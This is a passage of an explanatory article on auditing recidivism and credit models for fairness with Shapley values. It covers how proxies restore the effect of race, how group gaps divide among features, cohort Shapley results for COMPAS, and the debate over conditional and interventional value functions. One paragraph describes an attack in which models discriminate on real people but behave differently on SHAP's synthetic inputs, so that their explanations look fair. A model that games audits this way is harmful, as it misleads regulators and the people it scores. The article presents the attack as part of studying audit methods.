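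The population from the first counterexample shows how much of the effect returns. Suppose a biased decision-maker scores people by

0.7 − 0.3P − 0.1A

The gap between the groups' average scores is 0.16, of which 0.06 comes from priors and 0.10 from race. A developer trains a new model on these scores without race. Of the people with few priors, 40 per cent have A = 1, so their average score is 0.7 − 0.04 = 0.66. Of those with many priors, 60 per cent have A = 1, so their average is 0.4 − 0.06 = 0.34. The new model therefore subtracts 0.32 for many priors instead of 0.30. The gap falls to 0.32 × 0.2 = 0.064, which includes 0.004 of the original 0.10 effect of race, now attributed to priors.

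If priors were a stronger proxy, with rates of 80 and 20 per cent, the model would subtract 0.36 for many priors and restore 0.036 of the 0.10. The share restored is the square of the correlation between race and the proxy, so the correlation of 0.2 in the first case gives 4 per cent and the correlation of 0.6 in the second gives 36 per cent. Several weak proxies together can predict race much better than any one of them, so a model with many features can restore more.

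Grabowicz and colleagues propose a way to prevent this transfer. The developer trains the model with race, then runs it on each person once for every race and averages the outputs, weighting each by the size of that racial group. In the example, this gives 0.7 − 0.3P − 0.05. Priors keep their original effect, and the gap is 0.06.

They tested the method on the COMPAS data after removing 500 Black defendants who had not reoffended, which exaggerates the association between race and reoffending. Their effect sizes therefore don't describe Broward County, but the comparison between methods is still informative. Their model gave race no influence and kept the influence of age and priors close to its original level. Most of the other fairness methods they tested had smaller gaps in demographic parity, but those methods either used race or changed the influence of age or priors. Keeping race out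 of the calculation and equalizing the outcomes were different goals, and no method achieved both without changing how the model used legitimate features.

Correcting biased individual decisions can also leave most of a group disparity in place. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports an experiment that flagged decisions as biased if they changed when the protected information changed, and then reversed all the flagged decisions. In the COMPAS data, this raised the disparate impact ratio only from 0.645 to 0.703, where 1 means parity. The paper attributes the remaining disparity to other features that are correlated with the protected attributes.

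### Models trained for equal outcomes

Wang and colleagues tested both directions of the supposed equivalence. They used neural networks on seven datasets, one of them synthetic, and averaged the results over ten runs. First they trained the networks to treat similar people from different groups alike. This reduced the SHAP values of the protected attribute almost to zero in every dataset. But in the COMPAS data, where the networks predicted reoffending, the demographic parity gap rose slightly, from 0.239 to 0.261.

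The gap fell in every dataset except COMPAS, and the average over all seven fell from 0.191 to 0.122. These results don't establish that a smaller contribution from the protected attribute brings a model closer to parity, because the training affected how the networks used every feature. In data on law school students, the gap fell from 0.201 to 0.063 even though the original network's use of race had not clearly favored either racial group, so most of that improvement must have come from other features.

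Wang and colleagues then trained networks to satisfy demographic parity, using three established methods. The gaps became much smaller, but the SHAP values of the protected attribute shifted in favour of the disadvantaged group instead of shrinking towards zero. In the COMPAS data, the ordinary network had not clearly favoured either racial group, but the networks trained for parity did. The networks used race to offset differences in other features, as the model with 0.06A does.

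In a third experiment, Wang and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to each dataset, keeping only the protected attribute and features weakly correlated with it, then changed the attribute's weight by hand. A gap remained when the weight was zero. As they moved the weight in favour of the disadvantaged group, the gap shrank and then grew in the other direction. In the invented table above, too, the gap is smallest at a weight other than zero.

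Cesaro and Cozman (2019), in *Measuring Unfairness through Game-Theoretic Interpretability*, had earlier compared SHAP values with fairness measures before and after correcting the data by reweighing. They trained logistic regression, random forest and gradient boosting models on four datasets: Adult, German credit applicants, Taiwanese credit card holders and COMPAS. Training each type of model on both the original and the reweighed data gave 24 models.

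Reweighing changes how much each person counts in training, so that the outcome is no longer associated with the protected attribute. A person's weight is the share of people who would have their combination of group and outcome if group and outcome were independent, divided by the actual share. If 25 per cent of people would be White and have a good outcome under independence, but 30 per cent do, each of them gets a weight of 25/30, or about 0.83. People in under-represented combinations get weights above 1.

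Cesaro and Cozman subtracted the average SHAP value of the protected attribute in the advantaged group from the average in the disadvantaged group. After reweighing, this difference moved in the disadvantaged group's favour or stayed the same, and so did both measures of group fairness. The difference was much more closely related to equality of opportunity than to disparate impact. They judged this from plots and reported no correlation coefficient.

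One possible reason is that equality of opportunity compares people with the same outcome. Features that predict the outcome differ less between groups once the outcome is held fixed, so the direct effect of the protected attribute makes up more of the remaining gap. How much less they differ depends on how well they predict the outcome. In the priors-only example above, the gap barely narrowed among non-reoffenders.

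The SHAP difference is less closely related to disparate impact, and in some cases the two measures disagreed. For the Taiwanese data, and for gradient boosting on the German data, the SHAP difference and the gap in equality of opportunity both approached zero after reweighing, but the disparate impact ratio was still not close to 1. In several other cases, the SHAP difference changed sign to favour the disadvantaged group, but that group's predictions never became more favourable than the other group's.

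Reweighing reduced the mean absolute contribution of the protected attribute in the other datasets, but in COMPAS it increased the contribution of race while the measures of group fairness improved. Cesaro and Cozman suggest that this is related to individual fairness, because similar people also received more consistent predictions after reweighing.

Their choice of inputs may also have played a part. The variables they list for COMPAS include the tool's own score for violent reoffending and a column that records whether the person reoffended at any time. If the models used that column to predict reoffending within two years, they were predicting the outcome from a near copy of it. The COMPAS results are therefore poor evidence about an ordinary recidivism model, though they show that a larger contribution of race can accompany a smaller gap.

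### Choosing whose predictions to correct

Jain and colleagues also used contributions of race to correct a model. They trained their own XGBoost model, separate from the COMPAS mimic, to predict whether people in the COMPAS data would avoid reoffending. They wanted to equalize an error measure that weights the false positive and false negative rates equally. A false positive here is a person wrongly expected not to reoffend.

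They started from a method that Pleiss and colleagues published in 2017. It randomly selects some members of the group with the lower error cost and replaces their predictions with the group's base rate, the share of the group that did not reoffend. The replacements are less accurate, so the group's error cost rises towards the other group's. Black defendants had the slightly lower error cost in this model, so the method changed some of their predictions.

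Jain and colleagues replaced the random selection with one based on the contribution of race. Their rule first selects people whose predictions race had moved further from the base rate, either because the prediction was above it and the contribution of race was positive, or because the prediction was below it and the contribution was negative. Jain and colleagues argue that this is fairer to individuals because it changes the predictions that race had distorted most. The rule selected 224 of 1,555 people.

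Adding the two error rates they report for each group gives the following totals.

| | White defendants | Black defendants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0.850 | 0.819 | 0.031 |
| After random selection | 0.850 | 0.840 | 0.010 |
| After selection by race's contribution | 0.850 | 0.890 | 0.040, in the opposite direction |

Random selection removed about two-thirds of the difference. Selection by the contribution of race reversed the difference and made it larger, so that Black defendants now had the higher cost. The model's accuracy for Black defendants fell from 0.680 to 0.665 with random selection and to 0.643 with selection by the contribution of race. Jain and colleagues nonetheless describe the group fairness of the two methods as "on par". They don't report repeated runs, so chance could account for part of the difference between the methods.

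The contribution of race measures how much the race column changed a person's prediction, but an error cost also depends on every other feature and on whether the person reoffended. Correcting the predictions with the largest contributions therefore does not necessarily equalize the errors. The new rule raised the error cost for Black defendants by 0.071, more than three times as much as random selection did. It probably selected people with more extreme predictions, for which the base rate is a worse substitute.

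The number of people to correct had been calculated for random selection, and the new rule required fewer. If the effect is proportional to the number of people selected, changing about 100 predictions instead of 224 would have closed the gap.

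## What is gained by comparing the contributions of every feature?

SHAP calculates contributions for every feature, not just race. If an auditor compares all of them between groups, the differences add up to the whole gap in average scores, including the part that comes from features such as prior offences.

### Dividing the gap among the features

SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* is an article in the software's documentation, based on a 2020 workshop paper by Scott Lundberg. It starts from the rule that a person's contributions add up to their prediction minus the average prediction. The auditor averages the predictions and the contributions over the people in group a, does the same for group b, and subtracts. The average prediction is the same for both groups, so it cancels. With φ_j for the contribution of feature j, the result is

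mean score in a − mean score in b = Σ over all features j of [ mean φ_j in a − mean φ_j in b ]

Each bracket is one feature's share of the gap. If group a has the higher average, a positive share widens the gap and a negative share narrows it.

Consider an invented model with three features: race (A), many priors (P) and being under 25 (U).

f = 0.8 − 0.05A − 0.3P − 0.2U

The two groups are the same size. In group A = 1, 60 per cent of people have many priors and 35 per cent are under 25. In group A = 0, the figures are 40 and 25 per cent. The formula for linear models gives these contributions:

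| Feature | Mean contribution, A = 0 | Mean contribution, A = 1 | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | +0.025 | −0.025 | 0.05 |
| Many priors | +0.03 | −0.03 | 0.06 |
| Under 25 | +0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Total | +0.065 | −0.065 | 0.13 |

The groups' average scores are 0.63 and 0.50, which do differ by 0.13. An auditor who looked only at race would have found 0.05.

The full comparison also gives the right answer for both counterexamples in the previous section. In the model that used only priors, race has a share of 0 and priors a share of 0.06, so the total shows the gap that the race test missed. When the developer adds 0.06 for everyone with A = 1, race's share becomes −0.06 and the total is zero.

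For equality of opportunity, the auditor averages the same contributions over only the people who did not reoffend. Suppose that among them, 45 per cent of group A = 1 have many priors and 25 per cent are under 25 years old, while in group A = 0 the figures are 30 and 20 per cent.

| Feature | Share of the gap, everyone | Share of the gap, people who did not reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.05 | 0.05 |
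| Many priors | 0.06 | 0.045 |
| Under 25 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Total | 0.13 | 0.105 |

Race contributes the same amount in both columns, so the tests that use only race can become identical. The totals differ because the two groups' non-reoffenders resemble each other more in age and record than the groups as a whole do. Comparing every feature therefore lets the auditor distinguish the criteria again. For equalized odds, the auditor repeats the calculation among people who reoffended.

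### Limits of comparing averages

The decomposition covers average scores, so it can miss differences in the decisions a court makes with a cut-off. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.5, while half of the other group scores 0.3 and half 0.7. The averages are equal, so the shares add up to zero. But if a low-risk rating requires a score of at least 0.6, half of the second group would get one and nobody in the first would. The result also depends on the unit of the scores. The examples in the SHAP documentation use log-odds, and two groups with equal average log-odds can have different average probabilities.

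Comparing the whole distribution of each feature's contributions can still miss a difference between groups. Mougan and colleagues give a counterexample in which a model subtracts one fair coin flip from another, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. People whose two flips match form one group, and everyone else forms the other. Each flip's contribution has the same distribution in both groups, but people whose flips match all score 0 and the others score −1 or 1. Comparing one feature at a time can't detect this difference because the groups differ only in how the two features combine.

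*Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (2025) has a similar difficulty with a measure of unfairness that accounts for more than average scores. Even for linear models, the features' shares add up to the total only approximately, and only if the features are uncorrelated within each group. Otherwise, the decomposition needs extra terms for combinations of features.

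### Simulated loan applicants

The SHAP documentation tests the decomposition on 10,000 simulated loan applicants, about half of them women. An XGBoost model predicts who will default from job history, reported income, credit inquiries and late payments. A higher output means a higher risk, which is worse for the applicant. Men and women are equally likely to default, so any gap comes from an error that Lundberg deliberately added to the data.

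When the data understated women's incomes, the model predicted a higher average risk for women, and the decomposition correctly attributed the gap to reported income. When the data omitted some of the women's defaults, no gap appeared, because none of the four features was correlated with sex. Lundberg then added a fifth feature that was correlated with sex, a score for purchases from "brand X". The model used this score as a proxy for sex and predicted a lower risk for women.

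He next combined the missing defaults with an error that understated women's job histories. The missing defaults lowered women's predicted risk and the job history error raised it, so the average scores of men and women showed no measurable gap. The decomposition revealed both effects, with brand X and job history contributing in opposite directions. The errors still harmed individuals, since a woman who had never bought from brand X got a worse credit score than she should have.

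Finally, Lundberg added sex as an input. Brand X's entire share moved to sex, while job history's share did not change. He concluded that brand X's share came from the missing defaults and job history's share came from the error in that input.

Real data would rarely give such a clear result. Each tree in the model had only one split, so the model was additive in log-odds and had no interactions to divide among the features. Lundberg also knew that men and women defaulted equally often, which an auditor of real lending or recidivism data does not know.

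### Adding race to a mimic model

An auditor can make the same comparison by training one mimic without race and another with it. In the previous section, a biased decision-maker scored people by 0.7 − 0.3P − 0.1A. The mimics' gaps divide as follows:

| | Share of priors | Share of race | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mimic without race | 0.064 | – | 0.064 |
| Mimic with race | 0.060 | 0.100 | 0.160 |

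The mimic reproduces less than half of the decision-maker's gap without race, but when race is included it reproduces the whole gap and attributes the true share of it to priors. An auditor therefore has a good reason to include race in a mimic, even if a developer would leave it out of a model meant for use. The SHAP documentation similarly explains that adding sex enlarges the gap but helps to explain it.

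The share is harder to interpret for COMPAS than for the simulation. A mimic learns from COMPAS scores, so it uses race to account for any difference between the groups' scores that the other features in ProPublica's file can't explain. That difference could come from questionnaire answers the file lacks, such as those on work and education.

### Fairness Shapley values

In 2020, Begley and colleagues proposed explaining the gap itself instead of explaining each score and then comparing groups. They multiply each person's output by a weight that depends on the person's group:

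g(x) = f(x) / P(A = 0) for people in group A = 0

g(x) = −f(x) / P(A = 1) for people in group A = 1

They then calculate Shapley values for g in the usual way. The weight always follows the person's real group, even when the calculation replaces the race column. The average of a feature's values over everyone is its fairness Shapley value, Φ_j, and these add up to the parity gap:

Σ Φ_j = mean score in group A = 0 − mean score in group A = 1

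Suppose 40 per cent of people are in group A = 0. When all the features are known, the average of g is 0.4 × (mean₀/0.4) − 0.6 × (mean₁/0.6), which is the difference between the group means. When no features are known, everyone's expected output is the overall average, so the positive and negative weights cancel and the average of g is zero. The features' contributions therefore add up to the difference between the group means.

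With the same output and background data, this method gives exactly the same shares as the SHAP decomposition. Each person's weight is fixed, so by linearity a feature's contribution to g is that weight times its contribution to f. In the three-feature example, the weights are 2 and −2. Race contributes +0.025 for people with A = 0 and −0.025 for people with A = 1, so the weighted contribution is 0.05 for everyone, as in the table. For equalized odds, Begley and colleagues average only over people with the same outcome and use each group's share of those people as the weight's denominator.

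Because the features' shares must add up to the gap, a developer can't hide it by suppressing one feature's share. In the previous section's experiment, retraining an income model to ignore sex raised the shares of other features and hardly changed the total.

Begley and colleagues also trained a correction that reduced the gap in an income model. Since Shapley values are linear, each feature's share in the corrected model is its share in the original plus its share in the correction. The gap in the corrected model was small because the effects of sex and relationship almost exactly offset those of marital status and the other features. They used the COMPAS data to compare the accuracy of several correction methods, but published no fairness Shapley values for that dataset.

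### The equal-treatment test

Mougan and colleagues argue that a model still treats groups differently when the effects of its features offset each other. Under their definition, a model provides equal treatment only if the full set of contributions is independent of group membership. A prediction is the sum of its contributions and a constant, so equal treatment implies demographic parity. The converse is false, because different contributions can add up to the same scores.

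To test for equal treatment, the auditor splits the data into three parts. They train the model on the first part, unless they already have one. On the second, they calculate the contributions and train another classifier, the "inspector", to predict each person's group from them. On the third, they measure the inspector's AUC. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a significantly higher one is evidence of unequal treatment. The inspector receives all of a person's contributions together, so a sufficiently flexible inspector could also detect the difference in the coin-flip example.

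Mougan and colleagues applied the test to XGBoost models trained on census data from California. For comparison, they tested demographic parity by training a second inspector on the models' predictions alone. The table shows some of their results, averaged over 100 random samples.

| Prediction task and groups | AUC from contributions | AUC from predictions | Wasserstein distance between predictions |
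|---|---|---|---|
| High income, Asian and "Other" | 0.794 | 0.709 | 0.256 |
| High income, White and Black | 0.613 | 0.570 | 0.080 |
| Commute over 20 minutes, Asian and Black | 0.677 | 0.502 | 0.010 |
| Same address a year earlier, Asian and Black | 0.672 | 0.503 | 0.012 |

With people assigned to groups at random in the income data, the AUC from contributions was 0.501. In the last two rows, the predictions reveal almost nothing about a person's group, but the contributions reveal a good deal. The models reached similar predictions for the two groups in different ways. For income, education was one of the features that most distinguished the groups, and weekly working hours distinguished them less.

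The result depends on the inspector. For one XGBoost income model, the AUC ranged from 0.634 with a decision tree to 0.821 with logistic regression. An AUC near 0.5 could therefore be due only to a weak inspector. The AUC also does not show which group benefits or by how many points.

Mougan and colleagues leave out the protected attribute's own contribution, which would often reveal a person's group. Their test can therefore miss a model's direct use of race. If a model subtracts 0.1 when A = 1 and its other features are independent of race, the inspector cannot tell the groups apart (its AUC is 0.5), although the model fails demographic parity. An auditor testing a COMPAS mimic that includes race would still have to compare the contributions of race separately.

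The term "equal treatment" is also open to dispute. The previous section's model used only priors, so two people with the same record always get the same score. But 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other have many priors, so an inspector could reach an AUC of 0.60. Mougan and colleagues say equal treatment is the right aim in blind peer review. Yet a reviewer who judged only the quality of papers would fail their test if papers from one country were better on average. The test detects any use of features whose values differ between groups, which is a much broader category than basing decisions on race.

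*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes essentially the same inspector. The test needs no outcome data, so an auditor could use it for monitoring before anyone knows who reoffended.

### Explaining a gap in decisions

The 2026 framework of Amri-Jouidel and colleagues covers yes-or-no decisions as well as the statistical tests described earlier. It uses Shapley values twice, first to measure the gap between groups and then to divide that gap among the features.

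In the first stage, the groups take the place of features. The value of a set of groups is the classifier's rate for those people, such as the share of high earners it correctly identifies, divided by the rate a random classifier would achieve. With two groups, their Shapley values are

φ(group 1) = ½ [ v(both) + v(1) − v(2) ]

φ(group 2) = ½ [ v(both) + v(2) − v(1) ]

The two Shapley values differ by v(1) − v(2), which is the ordinary gap in rates divided by the random classifier's rate. They are equal exactly when the model satisfies the criterion, so the first stage defines fairness in terms of Shapley values without creating a new criterion.

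In the second stage, the method recalculates the groups' values for every combination of features, with the other features dropped, and averages the changes. SHAP instead fills in removed features from other people's records, so the two methods can give different shares.

Amri-Jouidel and colleagues tested equality of opportunity between men and women in the Adult income data, so they compared only people who earned more than $50,000. Their classifier used four features.

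| Feature | Contribution for men | Contribution for women | Share of the gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.424 | −0.006 | 0.430 | 0.366 to 0.493 |
| Weekly hours | 0.257 | −0.023 | 0.281 | 0.217 to 0.344 |
| Education | 0.181 | 0.114 | 0.067 | −0.035 to 0.169 |
| Marital status | 0.185 | 0.481 | −0.296 | −0.439 to −0.152 |
| Total | 1.047 | 0.565 | 0.482 | 0.407 to 0.557 |

The random classifier's rate was 0.5, so a total of 0.482 means the model correctly identified high-earning men about 24 percentage points more often than high-earning women. Age and weekly hours widened the gap, and marital status narrowed it. Education's contribution was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

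Separate figures for each group help predict the effect of a correction. If a feature raises the rate for both groups but more for men, reducing its influence narrows the gap by making both groups worse off. If it raises the rate for men and lowers it for women, reducing its influence makes women better off and men worse off.

The figures for marital status conflict with other analyses of the same data. Begley and colleagues found that marital status added substantially to the gap between men and women, and Amri-Jouidel and colleagues cite another study that identified it as a main source of unfairness. Begley and colleagues examined demographic parity, used twelve features including sex, and removed features differently. Any of these choices could account for the change of sign, so an auditor can't treat a feature's share as a fixed property of the data.

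A feature's share of the gap also depends on the rule used to divide it. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues repeated the analysis with four alternatives to the Shapley value. The share of marital status ranged from −0.402 to −0.019, and that of education from −0.152 to 0.076. They count a feature as contributing to unfairness if its effect is significant under at least three of the five rules. Agreement among the rules is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent tests would be, because every rule uses the same data and one is the average of two others.

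The confidence intervals also treat the trained classifier as fixed, so they don't account for how it would vary with a different training sample.

Amri-Jouidel and colleagues then corrected the decisions with a method from Hardt and colleagues. The total fell from 0.482 to 0.047, and none of the remaining differences was significant. They caution that a model can satisfy a criterion and still show such differences, because positive and negative shares can cancel. The criterion guarantees equal contributions for every feature only if it also holds for every combination of features.

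### Whether a share is justified

A feature's share shows where a gap arises in the model's calculation, but not whether the gap is fair. The SHAP documentation makes this point in its example about income. If the data understate women's incomes, the lender should correct the records. If women do earn less, the lender has to decide how to treat a real difference in risk. The decomposition assigns the gap to reported income in both cases.

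Prior offences raise the same problem. In the three-feature example, priors account for 0.06 of the 0.13 gap. The 0.06 would be the same whether one group had committed more offences or the police had arrested its members more readily for the same conduct.

Begley and colleagues suggest weighing each feature's share of the gap against its contribution to accuracy. In their income model, marital status contributed the most to accuracy but also added a great deal to the gap. This comparison is less helpful for recidivism because unequal policing can make priors better predictors of recorded arrests without justifying their share of the gap.

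The auditor can also decide in advance which differences are acceptable. Begley and colleagues extend their method to conditional demographic parity, which compares only people who have the same values of chosen features. An auditor who accepts differences due to priors would compare people with the same number of priors. In the three-feature example, the gap would be 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07 if age is unrelated to priors within each group. The calculation can't show whether the auditor was right to accept those differences.

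Comparing similar cases can also reveal a difference that the overall figures don't show. Giudici and Neelakantan, in *Shapley values and fairness* (2024), analysed 157,269 mortgage applications in New York. Race accounted for 3 per cent of total feature importance in a random forest trained on the whole dataset, and 91 per cent in one trained only on large loans. These are relative shares from two separately trained models, so they don't show that race had thirty times the effect on large loans.

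*On Explaining Unfairness* (2024), an overview of the field, objects that dividing a gap among features ignores the causal relations between them. It describes an alternative, which divides the gap among causal paths from the protected attribute to the outcome. One path might run from race through policing to prior arrests and then to the score, and another from race through age. To use this method, the auditor must know or assume which factors cause which. ProPublica's file records how many priors each defendant had, but not how heavily the police patrolled their neighbourhood.

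## Can race be given a contribution when the model never used it?

Race can be given a contribution if the auditor removes features in a different way. SHAP's hybrids show how the output changes when someone alters the race column, so race gets zero in any model that lacks that column. An auditor can instead calculate how a person's expected output changes once their race is known. Race then gets a contribution for the information it carries about the output, even if the model doesn't use it.

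### Averaging over people who match

To find v(S) in this version, the auditor averages the output over people who share the defendant's values for the features in S:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

When only race is known, the method for computing conditional Shapley values draws the defendant's priors from people of the same race, whereas the hybrid method draws them from everyone in the data.

This example again uses the priors-only model, f = 0.7 − 0.3P, and its two equal groups. In these groups, 60 per cent of people with A = 1 and 40 per cent of those with A = 0 have many priors. The table shows the expected output for a defendant with A = 1 and P = 1.

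| What the auditor knows | Hybrids | People who match |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| A = 1 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| P = 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| A = 1 and P = 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

When the expected output is averaged over matching people, adding race first lowers it from 0.55 to 0.52, a change of −0.03. Adding race after priors changes nothing, because priors already determine the output. The contribution of race is the average of these two changes, −0.015. It is the same for everyone else with A = 1, and +0.015 for everyone with A = 0. Race therefore accounts for 0.03 of the 0.06 gap between the groups' average scores, and priors account for the other 0.03.

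The split is even because Shapley values average over all orders of the features, and race comes first in half of them. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) show in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that adding a redundant feature changes such a split. Suppose the file also contains a neighbourhood code that matches race exactly. Everyone's score stays the same, but race now comes first in only a third of the orders, so its contribution shrinks from −0.015 to −0.010. Race, neighbourhood and priors then each account for 0.02 of the gap.

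Conditional contributions don't test demographic parity either. The model f = 0.7 − 0.3P + 0.06A gives both groups an average score of 0.58. Learning someone's race first doesn't change their expected score, but learning it after their priors does. Race therefore gets an average contribution of about +0.014 in group A = 1 and −0.014 in group A = 0, despite the equal averages. Only the order with race first measures the gap in average scores, and an auditor can get the same figure by comparing those averages directly.

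### Cohort Shapley

Averaging over matching people usually requires a statistical model of how the features vary together. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2019) proposed a simpler method, cohort Shapley, which uses only the people in the data.

The auditor starts with the average score of everyone in the file, then reveals the defendant's features one at a time, each time dropping the people who don't match. For a young Black man, the remaining cohort might shrink to Black defendants, then to Black men, then to Black men under 25. Race's contribution in that order is the change in the cohort's average score when the auditor reveals race. The average of this change over all orders is race's cohort Shapley value.

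This requires a table of features and recorded scores, but no access to COMPAS and no mimic. The auditor can also replace the scores with another column, such as whether each person reoffended or whether COMPAS was wrong about them.

The main difficulty is that cohorts can become too small. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe the extreme case, in which a person shares no values with anyone else in the data. Revealing any one feature then leaves only that person in the cohort, so every feature gets the same contribution whatever the model does. To avoid this, the auditor has to group similar values into bands. Mase and colleagues used five bands for priors and three for age in the COMPAS data. With two values each for race, sex and type of charge, there are 120 possible combinations for 5,278 defendants, an average of about 44 people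 per combination.

### Results for COMPAS

In their 2021 analysis, Mase and colleagues coded COMPAS scores of 5 to 10 as 1, a prediction that the person would reoffend, and lower scores as 0. A positive contribution is therefore bad for the defendant. The last column of the table subtracts the White average from the Black average.

| Feature | Black defendants | White defendants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
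| Race | +0.067 | −0.101 | 0.168 |
| Prior offences | +0.016 | −0.024 | 0.040 |
| Age | +0.012 | −0.018 | 0.030 |
| Type of charge | +0.003 | −0.004 | 0.007 |
| Sex | 0.000 | −0.001 | 0.001 |
| Total | +0.098 | −0.148 | 0.246 |

Race's contribution was positive for every Black defendant and negative for every White defendant, and it accounted for about two-thirds of the gap in predictions.

That doesn't mean COMPAS used race to produce two-thirds of the gap, because when race comes first, it gets credit for the whole 0.246, including the part due to differences in age and criminal record. Its share falls as the auditor reveals more features before it. If the share falls evenly, it must end near 0.09 to average 0.168. Black and White defendants who match on the other four features would then differ by roughly nine percentage points, close to the distances of 0.100 and 0.110 that Jain and colleagues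 found with their mimic. Questionnaire answers missing from the file or differences within the bands could explain some or all of that remainder.

The racial difference was larger among men. The average contributions of race were +0.072 for Black men and −0.112 for White men, compared with +0.045 for Black women and −0.065 for White women.

### Errors and false positives

Mase and colleagues also analysed the residual, Y − Ŷ, where Ŷ is the prediction coded as above. The residual is 1 for someone who reoffended despite a low rating, −1 for someone who didn't reoffend despite a higher-risk rating, and 0 if the rating was right. Because Shapley values are additive, a feature's contribution to the residual is its contribution to the outcome minus its contribution to the prediction.

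| Average contribution of race to | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | +0.067 | −0.101 |
| Recorded reoffending | +0.032 | −0.048 |
| Residual | −0.035 | +0.054 |
| False positive | +0.022 | −0.033 |

Race was about twice as informative about the prediction as about actual reoffending. Black defendants reoffended less often than their ratings predicted, and White defendants more often.

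The residuals are weak evidence of bias, however, because a yes-or-no rating exaggerates differences in risk. Suppose a tool correctly estimates that everyone in one group has a 60 per cent chance of reoffending and everyone in another has a 40 per cent chance. With a cut-off of 50 per cent, it would predict reoffending for the whole first group and for nobody in the second. The average residuals would be −0.4 for the first group and +0.4 for the second, even though the risk estimates were correct.

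The false positive figures cover all defendants, including reoffenders, who can't be false positives. Because more Black than White defendants reoffended, including reoffenders makes the racial difference look smaller. For a few people, race contributed in the opposite direction from the rest of their group. When Mase and colleagues kept only people who had not reoffended, as equality of opportunity requires, the two groups' contributions separated clearly and the disadvantage for Black defendants was larger.

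An auditor who examined only the predictions, and not the errors, would have judged sex unimportant, because it contributed just −0.002 to women's predictions on average. But it contributed −0.085 to their recorded reoffending, and therefore −0.083 to their residuals. COMPAS's ratings barely distinguished women from men, although women reoffended less often, and sex raised women's average chance of a false positive by 0.044. The average contribution to predictions also doesn't show that sex contributed +0.025 for White women and −0.025 for Black women.

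### Bootstrap intervals

Mase and colleagues used the Bayesian bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in the residual results. They gave each person a random weight, drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, recalculated every cohort average with those weights, and repeated this 1,000 times. The spread of the results shows how much a contribution might vary in another sample of defendants. This is simpler than calculating intervals for Jain and colleagues' audit because there is no mimic to retrain.

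Race's average contribution to the residual was significantly negative for Black defendants and significantly positive for White defendants, among both men and women. The method also works for individuals, because no weight is zero, so a defendant never drops out of their own cohort. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, applied it to the Black defendant for whom race's contribution to the residual was most negative, and found more uncertainty than for the group averages. They note that the analysis doesn't account for their choosing this defendant because of the extreme value.

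The intervals account for variation between samples but not for the choice of bands or the effect of missing features. Mase and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether COMPAS is fair. They say that a variable missing from the data could change the size or even the sign of some effects, and that experts in criminal justice would need to decide which defendants and features to include.

### Should an unused feature get zero?

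Sundararajan and Najmi argue that if a developer keeps a feature out of a model for fairness, a conditional method may still give it a large contribution, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model responds to it. In their test on diabetes data, a linear model used only three of ten features, but the conditional method also gave non-zero contributions to the other seven.

Janzing and colleagues, who also defend the hybrid method, describe a model that returns its first input and ignores its second, which always has the same value. The conditional method splits the credit equally between the two inputs, although changing the second would not affect the output.

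The argument against assigning zero to unused features is that it would clear every model that leaves out race, including one that uses proxies for it. Mase and colleagues accept that crediting unused features is controversial but consider it essential in fairness audits, because otherwise an auditor can't detect redlining. The choice of rule determines the result for COMPAS. The questionnaire has no race item, so the zero rule automatically makes the contribution of race to the real score zero.

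Hybrids also make deliberate deception possible. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack by Slack and others, who built models that discriminated against real people but behaved differently on the unlikely combinations of features that SHAP creates. SHAP's explanations then made the models look fair. Cohort Shapley is not vulnerable to this attack because it uses no hybrids.

But a non-zero conditional contribution shows only that the scores carry information about race, which doesn't prove redlining. In the priors-only model, race contributes −0.015 for people with A = 1 whether the developer chose priors to disadvantage that group or because they predict reoffending.

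Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right method depends on what it is used for. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, then replaced applicants' features with average values, starting with those that had contributed most to the predicted risk. The predicted risk fell much faster when they ranked features by the hybrid method, because the conditional method gave credit to features with little effect on the model. In a second experiment, they simulated patients' responses to a drug, making the responses depend on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional method found more of those 40 genes, because it also credited genes correlated with the ones the model used.

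A developer deciding whether to delete the race column needs the hybrid method. The conditional method suits a regulator who wants to know whether the scores of a model without that column still reflect race.

*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes a compromise in which a feature must get zero only if neither the model nor the data distribution varies with it. Race could then receive a contribution in the priors-only model, because having many priors is more common in one group. The choice remains unsettled. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes a tension between explaining the model and explaining the data, and notes that the two approaches can produce different contributions.

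### Ordering features by cause

Conditional Shapley values treat race and priors alike, even though race can affect a person's criminal record and a record can't affect their race. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, give up the symmetry property so that an auditor can average over only those orders that fit what is known about causes. In the priors-only model, the choice of order determines race's share of the gap:

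| Order | Share of race | Share of priors |
|---|---|---|
| Race first | 0.06 | 0 |
| Both orders equally | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Priors first | 0 | 0.06 |

Putting race first gives it credit for everything that follows from it, including differences in priors. Putting priors first shows whether race adds any information beyond them. That order makes sense if the auditor regards priors as a legitimate basis for the score, which is a moral rather than statistical judgment. If unequal policing produced the difference in priors, the auditor may prefer to put race first.

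Frye and colleagues tested the second approach on two simulated sets of university applicants. In the first, the university admitted 62 per cent of men and 38 per cent of women, but only because women applied more often to the more competitive department. In the second, applicants also benefited from referrals that the data did not record, and men received these more often. The university admitted similar shares, 64 per cent of men and 36 per cent of women.

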